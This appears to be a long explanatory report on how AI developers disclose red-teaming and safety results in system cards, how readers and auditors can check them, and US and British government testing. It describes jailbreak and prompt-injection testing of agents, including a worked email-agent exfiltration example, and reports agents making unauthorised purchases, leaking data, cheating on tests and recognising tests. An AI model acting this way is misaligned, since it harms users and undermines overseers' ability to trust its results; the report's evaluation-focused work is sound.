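The Gemini 3.7 Flash card gives safety scores as increases or decreases from an earlier model, so a reader can learn that the model has improved without learning how often it fails. Google states clearly that these scores come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming. Other developers could copy this statement, which prevents a likely misreading.

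xAI's cards vary in purpose. The company describes the main aim of its Grok 4.5 card as setting out the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations. For Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reported more on attacks. It tested the underlying model with a set of single-turn jailbreak templates and measured whether they got answers to requests that the model had previously refused. It also used AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection against agents. xAI found that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under attack. Single-turn templates don't cover an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, which OpenAI's multi-turn tests of Astra did.

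Meta calls the equivalent document for its Muse Spark model a Safety & Preparedness Report, so someone searching the company's site for a "system card" could miss it.

### Saying which version the testers attacked

A developer can say in a sentence or two which version it tested. For Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, xAI (2025) says it tested for abuse and concerning tendencies on the final release checkpoint, and for dangerous capabilities on a near-release one. For Grok 4.6, xAI says the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless the card notes an exception. Outside evaluators tested an early version of Grok 4.20, so their findings may differ from xAI's even if both tested well.

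A card is also more useful if it states how the tested version differs from the released one, including which is more capable. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Readers can probably apply a reassuring capability result from a stronger version to a weaker one, but they can't safely do the reverse. If the card describes the tested model only as "an early checkpoint", they can't tell which version was stronger.

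How much a model reasons before answering can also affect its results. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to represent most use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice is sensible, but the two sets of scores come from different conditions. For Astra, OpenAI reported several alignment results at the highest setting. A reader comparing these results with an older safety score would need to check the setting first.

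The instructions given to a model matter at least as much, as the Astra card's tests of office work show. OpenAI gave agents ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, then counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to ask the user before acting. Users get the policy by default.

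| Share of tests with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any harmful outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data, without the policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

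Astra's overall rate is less than a fifth of its predecessor's without the policy and a little over a third with it. The second comparison is closer to what users get, but a company could make the new model look much better by publishing only the first. OpenAI publishes both. The full figures also show that the policy didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which a reader couldn't have learned from the overall rate.

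The older model in a comparison may have changed too. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and may differ from the figures in the original cards. If a developer has updated last year's model, a reader can't measure progress by comparing last year's card with this year's, and has to use the comparison within the new card, where the developer at least ran both models on the same test.

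### Printing results before and after a fix

Suppose testers find that a jailbreak works 30 per cent of the time, the developer adds a classifier, and the rate falls to 2 per cent. People who use the ordinary product need the 2 per cent figure, but printing it alone hides how much the product depends on the classifier. Customers who run the model without the classifier need the 30 per cent figure, though printing only that one would alarm readers about a problem that the developer has mostly fixed.

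The second figure needs careful interpretation because the developer designed the fix with the known attack in mind. Retesting with the same prompts shows only whether the fix works on those prompts. Testing it against new ones requires an attacker that had no part in training. OpenAI had such a held-out attacker write half of the prompts in Astra's fixed set of jailbreaks, while the other half came from attackers that had also produced training data. OpenAI also reports confidence intervals, which help readers judge whether a small change after a fix could be noise.

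A fix can also have drawbacks, usually that the model stops answering some harmless requests. Anthropic reported on both sides of this trade-off for Fable 5.2, where the change reduced blocking. In early testing, its classifiers blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is plausible if the old classifiers blocked many harmless requests, but a reader would need attack results for both versions to check it.

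In its account of GPT-6.2, OpenAI makes a good start by admitting the drop in jailbreak resistance and describing its response. A complete card would also give the attack success rates for GPT-6 Astra and for GPT-6.2 before and after the adjustment, along with the change in refusals of harmless requests. Readers could then see whether the adjustment restored the earlier level of protection and whether it made the model less useful.

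Developers also correct their cards, and the Astra card has a dated change log. On 9 September, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training ended. It also said that it had not created training exercises specifically to prepare Astra for the test based on the Hugging Face break-in, though it did penalise cheating in general during training. This affects how much weight to give Astra's perfect result on that test.

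On the same day, to avoid confusion, OpenAI removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored. This was reasonable, but anyone who had already cited the chart could no longer point readers to it. OpenAI handled a later update better. When it changed some alignment tests on 22 September, it kept the original results in the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

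Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a publication or update date for each card, such as 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon. Readers can see from the date how recent a card is, but they need a change log to learn which findings have changed.

### Reporting an outside tester's disagreement

Results that agree with the company's own are the easiest to report. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic states in one sentence that external tests of the model's ability to do AI research were consistent with its conclusion. Such a sentence is accurate but gives readers little information, because it would be true whether the outside testers found the model far below a threshold or just below it.

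Anthropic's assessment of whether AI is speeding up its research uses a threshold of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Shortly before the Mythos 5.2 card came out, METR estimated that AI was already accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could be confident of that conclusion, because METR's range extends well above 2.

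METR's estimate concerned a newer model that Anthropic used internally, not Mythos 5.2, so the two assessments don't directly contradict each other. But Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability, so the estimate is still relevant. A good card entry would give METR's central estimate and range, identify the model it applied to, and explain why Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 had a smaller effect. Readers could then judge whether the difference between the models justifies the different conclusions.

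The Mythos 5.2 card also reports a case in which testers disagreed. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and thirteen thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders were less impressed with the reports, and gave none more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were judging how much the model had helped them, while the graders were judging whether the plans would work, so a single average would have hidden the difference. Anthropic recorded that teams had trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the results may understate what it could do in a better setup.

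OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 included a section on misaligned behaviour that UK AISI had found. Giving outside findings their own section helps readers distinguish them from the company's results. This works best when the tester writes the conclusion and the company replies underneath, because paraphrasing tends to soften criticism. If a contract gives the company the final decision on what appears, the company should disclose that in the card.

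Readers can follow up a disagreement only if they know who the testers were. The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, notes that Google mentions external raters who red-team the Gemini app but doesn't name them. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's review of Google's documents for Gemini 3 argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their detailed reports took longer. There are sometimes good reasons to protect individuals who work on weapons, but they rarely justify withholding an organisation's name.

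### What to withhold

A public card should leave out details that would directly help an attacker, such as the text of a working jailbreak, a description of an unfixed flaw precise enough to repeat, or the exact rules a classifier uses to decide what to block. In biology, even the expert's explanation of why an answer was dangerous may contain the dangerous information. The card can still describe how the attackers worked. OpenAI, for example, explains that its multi-turn attackers probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy, without reproducing any of their prompts.

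Most of what readers need is much less sensitive. An attacker gains little from learning that six testers spent three weeks on a checkpoint from July, or that two people graded each answer. Success rates are a harder case, because a breakdown by topic could show attackers where the model is weakest. But attackers can already test a public model, while a customer may have no other way to learn where it is weak. On balance, it is better to publish the rates once the developer has fixed the worst weaknesses, and to hold back the breakdown for any that remain unfixed.

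Developers often withhold more than this. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complains that Google repeatedly described tests in its Gemini 3 Pro card and claimed to have learned from them, but omitted the results. He found several such omissions in Anthropic's much longer card too, though he accepts that there can be reasons for them. A developer may want to keep a test secret so that future models can't train on it, or to protect a commercial method. Neither reason concerns the risk of helping attackers. If developers state the actual reason in the card, readers can judge whether it justifies the omission.

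If a company doesn't explain why a system card is late or leaves out red-team details, readers will guess. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late and lacked details of red teaming. Kevin Bankston, an expert in AI governance, told Fortune that this suggested Google had not finished its safety tests before release. He added that Google might instead have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model, which it was then calling a preview, was available to all its users. Google could have said in the card which explanation was right.

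Instead of publishing a report in full, a developer can remove the dangerous parts and keep the structure of the argument. Redactions are clearest when the developer marks each gap, gives the category of reason for it and says roughly how much text is missing. Readers can then tell whether a conclusion rests on evidence they haven't seen. METR also has the right to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions, which provides another check.

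Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supplements the company's cards in this way. Its section on misalignment supports a risk rating with eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also describes changes to the company's redaction policy. An argument in numbered steps is easier to redact honestly, because a reader can see which step a missing passage was meant to support. Anthropic includes Claude's review of the argument, but a company's own model can't replace an independent reader.

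A developer can also give a fuller version to people who have a duty to keep it confidential, such as a regulator or a government institute. These readers can ask for the transcripts and rerun the attacks. The public benefits from this only if they are allowed to say whether the public version is a fair summary, and do so.

As a last alternative, a developer can disclose at launch that a flaw exists and how severe it is, then publish the attack method after fixing the flaw. This suits a flaw in one classifier, which the developer can replace, but not a technique that works on many companies' models, since fixing one model leaves the others exposed.

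### A worked entry

Suppose a developer tests an email agent against prompt injection. Each attack tries to make the agent send a private file to a stranger. There are 300 attempts and no successes, and a first draft of the card reads:

> The model resisted 100% of prompt injection attacks in our testing.

The sentence is true, but a reader can't tell what the testers attacked, how hard they tried or what the result implies for someone using the agent. After asking the testers for the missing details, the developer might write this instead:

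> Testers attacked release candidate 3 while it ran as an email agent with its injection classifier on. An automated attacker, which the developer had not used in training, tried once in each of 300 scenarios to obtain a private file. A grading model recorded no successes. In an earlier check, it had caught 45 of 50 known successes. Allowing for those misses, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.1% for a single attempt in similar scenarios. With the classifier off, the same attacker succeeded in 12 of the 300 scenarios. The released model had further training after this test. Testers repeated 100 scenarios on it and recorded no successes, which gives a bound of 3.3%. They did not test repeated attempts at the same scenario. The agent asks the user for approval before it sends any attachment.

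The upper bound comes from the rule of three, which gives about 1 per cent for 300 independent attempts. The grader catches only 90 per cent of successes, so the developer divides by 0.9 and gets 1.1 per cent. The calculation treats the 90 per cent as exact, but it is only an estimate from a check on 50 transcripts.

The 12 successes with the classifier off show that the attacker could succeed, so the clean result with it on isn't merely due to a weak attack. They also indicate that anyone who builds on the model without the classifier can expect a success rate of around 4 per cent.

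The bound for the released model is three times as high because testers ran only a third as many scenarios on it, so the higher bound is not evidence that the extra training made the agent less safe. Customers should still plan around the 3.3 per cent figure, because it applies to the version they will use. If strangers sent the agent 10,000 attacks like these, up to about 330 successes would be compatible with the test. The developer therefore keeps the approval step even though no attack succeeded.

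How the attempts are spread across scenarios also matters. If the testers had made ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios, the total would still have been 300 and the first draft would have read the same. But the cautious calculation counts each scenario once, which leaves 30 trials. The upper bound on the chance of breaking a similar scenario within ten attempts would then be about 9.5 per cent, before any allowance for the grader.

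The longer entry leaves out the wording of the attacks and the classifier's rules, so it would not help someone attack the agent. It is too long for a card's opening summary, where the developer could write "None of 100 single attempts on the released model succeeded with the classifier on (95% upper bound 3.3%). We did not test repeated attempts."

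## Checking a published system card

Readers of a system card usually see the conclusion first, such as "the model does not reach the threshold", and have to work back to the evidence. Much of this work is looking for gaps, which takes more patience than expertise. The procedure below checks one claim at a time.

1. **Find the claim.** Copy its exact wording. "We found no evidence that the model reaches the threshold" is a weaker claim than "the model does not reach the threshold".
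2. **Find the tests behind it.** They may be in an appendix, a separate report or an earlier model's card. If the developer names no test, the claim is only an assurance.
3. **Check the version tested.** Note which safeguards were on, which tools the model had and how long it could reason.
4. **List the missing details.** Common ones are the number of attempts, the grader's error rate and the result that would have changed the conclusion.
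5. **Look for outside confirmation.** Find out who else tested the same thing, and who wrote the published account of their results.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, is a good case to practice on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, collects the relevant evidence. Google claimed that the model fell below the company's threshold for helping attackers with few or moderate resources make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said the model gave accurate and usable information, but its instructions for the critical stages were not complete or detailed enough.

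The tests included multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, and attack scenarios in which experts compared the model's help with what the web offers. Many of the details are in a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google changed the model after the last round of tests, but described the changes. It cited early results from a laboratory trial with novices, although that trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three outside groups (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) tested 3.1 Pro before release. Google wrote the summary of their findings and had the final say over it. Readers can therefore trace evidence for the claim, but the card presents the outside confirmation only in Google's words.

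### The STREAM checklist

Readers don't have to invent their own list of details to look for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a card, and outsiders can use it to judge one. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the card should state |
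|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat and ability that the test concerns; results that would establish or exclude a dangerous ability; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions; the scoring method; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation (getting the model to show its full ability) | The exact version; the safeguards switched on; the prompts, tools and other techniques used |
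| Performance | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people performed, who they were and how their test differed; or why there is no human comparison, and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have changed it; predictions about future performance; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; any notable disagreements |

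At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to one test, because some of them are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers, and another three only when a model does.

The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It leaves out red teaming and uplift studies, so a developer could meet every criterion and publish almost nothing about its red teaming. Many of the criteria are still useful for a red-team result, including those on the model version, the safeguards and the graders. But a reader also needs to know how many tries the attackers had at each target, how long they worked and whether they could adapt to the model's replies.

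### What reviewers found in three cards

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards came out in the spring and early summer of 2025, before STREAM did. They were among the most detailed of their time, so the average card was probably worse.

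For each chemical or biological benchmark, the researchers rated every applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Usually two of them worked independently, and then all three settled the disagreements. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one made the initial assessment. They also sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so their study measures how closely the cards fit that standard but can't establish whether it contains the right criteria.

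For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one card fully met the criterion. For another eight, at least one card met it partially, but none did so fully. No card met any of the remaining seven. Results for individual tests were much lower than these combined totals suggest. The o3 card at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The Opus 4 card met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and the Gemini card at most 5 of 19.

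None of the cards included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last omission matters most when a company relies on judgement. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, which they could later revise. OpenAI's thresholds in the GPT-6 Astra card come closer to this.

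A small difference in method can change what a reader concludes from a test result. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. The models had to choose one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder form in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. On that form o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent, so the easier form may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI stated which form it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so the example is more a reason to check a test's format before trusting a flat result than a criticism of OpenAI.

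Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The card therefore showed readers that Gemini was improving, but not that it had reached expert level on some tests. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison is flawed on the virology test, because the experts took a harder form of it than Gemini did.

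Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. A high score could mean the model recalls facts or can plan several steps of an attack, and these have very different implications. Publishing even one question, with the pathogen's name removed, would have helped readers judge which ability the test measures.

Three cards from one season can't represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that cards have become more detailed over time. Their findings are now most useful as a list of things to check in a card.

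### Tracing a score to its source

A score in a system card often has a short label that doesn't show what the testers measured. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard online record for each result, with a description of the benchmark and details of the test run and the model. Readers can use an Evaluation Card to find out what a number in a system card refers to, but it doesn't replace the system card.

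Each record places a score within up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark in an index run by the company Artificial Analysis. Another developer's "MATH" score might come from a different part of the family. A reader without such a record can still ask which part of the test produced the score and how the testers calculated it.

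The record then flags four kinds of problem:

- **Reproducibility:** settings that someone would need to rerun the test are missing.
- **Completeness:** the description of the benchmark has gaps.
- **Provenance:** only the developer, or only one outside party, has reported the result.
- **Comparability:** scores differ by more than 5 per cent between set-ups or between reporters.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no grades. They applied the method to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers can cross-check very few of them.

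When several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases. A similar gap between two models in different developers' cards may therefore come from differences in testing. The best comparison uses scores from a single tester who ran both models with the same settings.

The 5 per cent threshold ignores sampling noise, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. The records come largely from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so a setting missing from a record could still be in the developer's own card. Even a complete record can describe a bad test. The figures can still help a reader decide where to be most sceptical. Results that only the developer has reported make up 0.8 per cent of those for safety benchmarks but 15.1 per cent of those for benchmarks of agents, which carry out tasks on their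 own.

### Late cards, missing cards and missing tests

A model may have no system card to check when it is released. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first card some weeks later. The version that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a card, although its safety framework committed it to sharing test results.

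Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Grok 4's hacking results exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published in August. A company's current policy won't show readers what was dropped from earlier drafts, so it helps to compare when the model became available, when the card appeared, and when the company last changed the policy that the card refers to.

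A missing test is harder to notice than a missing card, but comparing a card with the developer's previous one can reveal it. Anthropic ran controlled uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and said so in the later card. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial by OpenAI since the GPT-5 card. Comparing rivals' cards can also reveal gaps. Anthropic and Google reported tests of manipulation for their models in early 2026, but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Meta's report on Muse Spark did not mention any. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 had no results on automating AI research.

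A test's absence from a system card doesn't prove that the company hid a bad result, but a plain statement like Anthropic's about Opus 4.7 leaves readers with less to guess.

Risk-related results can also appear outside the safety section. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but presented the score as an achievement rather than as part of a risk assessment. The performance tables are therefore also worth reading for evidence about hacking.

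### Who grades the companies

Most people won't check a card line by line, and may prefer a published grade. The Future of Life Institute's index includes a grade for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review, outside testing and bug bounties. The institute's staff gathered the evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance did the grading, though not every expert graded every subject. Each expert decided how much weight to give each topic, and the institute averaged their grades.

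| Company and model | Risk assessment | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Eight companies and non-profits, including Apollo Research and Irregular |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D− | Not stated |
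| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | None, by its own account |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | No public mention |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | No public mention |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | F | No public mention |

The institute found no uplift trial of any of these nine models. It also did not find that any of the companies had commissioned an independent review of its safety tests, which is different from letting outsiders run their own tests. These two gaps are more informative than the letters because readers can check them against the cards.

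The grades depend heavily on disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. For example, xAI reported in an earlier survey that it gave outsiders more than five weeks with Grok 4, but it didn't answer the 2026 survey, so the entry for Grok 4.1 gives no details of outside testing. xAI may have done less testing or only stopped describing it. In either case, a D− is a fair mark for the public evidence, but it doesn't measure how dangerous Grok is.

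The graders' work is also worth checking. The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table and C+ in its text. The underlying score, 2.28, is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, instead scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance section, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and the median was 18. The researchers deliberately set an ambitious standard. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score only 54 per cent.

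The scores for red teaming are lower still. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent for committing to open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. None scored above 10 per cent for committing to use red-team findings to revise its account of how harm could happen. This suggests that the companies' promises to test mostly cover dangers they already expect.

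These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the researchers didn't know whether the practice had continued and scored only what was in the framework. Anthropic has since replaced that framework with version 3.0. Companies also don't always keep their promises, as the missing Grok 4 card showed. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score so that others can check it.

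SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can grade companies differently for good reasons. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, while the institute places Google well ahead overall. Agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its panel assigned the grades separately.

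### Why developers leave things out

Reed and colleagues guess that developers left details out of the 2025 cards to avoid helping attackers, to keep test questions out of training data and to protect commercial methods.

OpenAI's contracts treat pre-release results as confidential, and the company told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators also prefer to keep their full findings private, including CAISI and UK AISI for some of their government testing. If a card names a government tester but gives few of its results, the tester rather than the company may have wanted them withheld.

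When a developer has a good reason for secrecy, Reed and colleagues recommend giving the full details to an independent third party, who then states publicly whether the testing followed good practice. Under STREAM, a developer gets credit for this if it explains that it withheld a detail for security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests using non-disclosure agreements and sending the most dangerous reports only to evaluators with strong security.

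### What an auditor could check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Careful reading of a system card can't solve the last problem, because a card may look complete even with its worst finding removed.

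They propose that independent auditors verify companies' safety and security claims using non-public information. Depending on the audit, this could include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. With full internal test reports and red-team transcripts, an auditor could count every run instead of only the published ones, regrade a sample of answers and compare the original findings with the card's wording. Interviews could reveal whether testers had objected to the conclusion. An auditor could also examine risks that a card about one released model may not cover, such as how the company uses unreleased models or protects them from theft.

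Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The second requires more access and a broader look at the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, which began nine months after the proposal, gives outsiders some of the information the second level requires.

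An audit can also go out of date. Companies change their models and the software around them, so a correct conclusion may become misleading within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A system card can go out of date in the same way, so a reader should check whether the developer has updated the model since the tests.

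Audits may not work as well as Brundage and colleagues hope, because there are few qualified auditors and, as they themselves warn, auditing could turn into box-ticking. To keep auditors independent of the companies that pay them, they call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from wider auditing. This is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't make their argument about withheld results any less sound. Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual outside audits of large developers from 2028.

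## Voluntary commitments and government testing in the United States and Britain

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law requiring developers to red-team a frontier model, or to let the government test it, before release. Both governments rely on companies' voluntary commitments and on the access companies choose to give.

### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House in July 2023. Nine more joined later. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders red-team every major release of a model more powerful than those already on the market. The testers were to look for misuse, harm to society, and dangers to national security such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The companies also agreed to publish a report on each such model's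 safety tests and limitations, which is roughly what a system card does.

On 30 October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), which includes the United States and Britain, issued a code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima AI Process. The code calls for both internal and independent external tests. It lists red teaming as one possible method, so a company could follow the code by using other kinds of test.

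At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised internal and external red teaming for severe and novel threats. Each also made the more demanding promise to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Some companies already had a framework, and others wrote their first one to keep this promise.

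None of the three texts sets a minimum length for a red-teaming campaign, a success rate that attacks must stay below, or a penalty for a company that does nothing. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, but reported no outside testing of GLM-5. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. No government penalised either company for breaking a commitment.

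The promises may still have had some effect. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, notes that Salesforce had reported improvements in its red teaming. MIT Technology Review had found that the companies had made some progress on red teaming but needed to do more to report publicly what their systems could do. FedScoop points out that the companies might have done these things without a pledge. It asked all 16 White House signatories whether they would keep their commitments under Trump, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, though Anthropic went on publishing system cards and using outside testers.

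### The 2023 duty to report results

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the day the G7 issued its code. The order went beyond voluntary promises and required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests and a description of what they had done to improve those results. They also had to report their training plans and how they protected the model's weights. These requirements initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

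A president needs authority from Congress to demand information from private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and require information from it for national defence. Critics thought he was using the law beyond its intended purpose of securing military supplies.

The order required companies to report their results, but it set no standard for a model to meet and gave officials no power to stop a release. Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the federal duty to report after less than 15 months.

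### The American and British institutes

The US government's AI testing office has kept working despite being renamed. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

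NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

The centre is also small and unstable. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

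NIST still publishes guidance. In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in issuing ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break the rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. Such guidance could help a developer prepare a test, but it gives the public no evidence about any particular model.

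Britain founded its institute in November 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. If the Associated Press comparison is right, the institute has roughly $80 million a year. It publishes more than the American centre, including its study of cheating in cyber tests and its results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

UK AISI also depends on consent, so developers control the timetable and can decline to take part. It had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a government institute among their listed pre-release testers. Other developers may have had government testing that they didn't disclose. On the public evidence, however, the institutes get good access to the companies that already do the most testing and little access to the rest when testing depends on consent.

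### How the order of June 2026 works

Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed the administration's approach. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, and Anthropic gave it to only about 50 organisations in April 2026. Officials worried about cyberattacks then argued for months with officials worried about regulation. Trump called off one planned signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded access to about 200 organisations.

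The process set out in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) starts with a benchmark. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology, or prone to ignoring its instructions, without reaching the threshold.

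A developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored or how close it came to the threshold. NIST, which includes the centre that had been testing frontier models, has only a consulting role.

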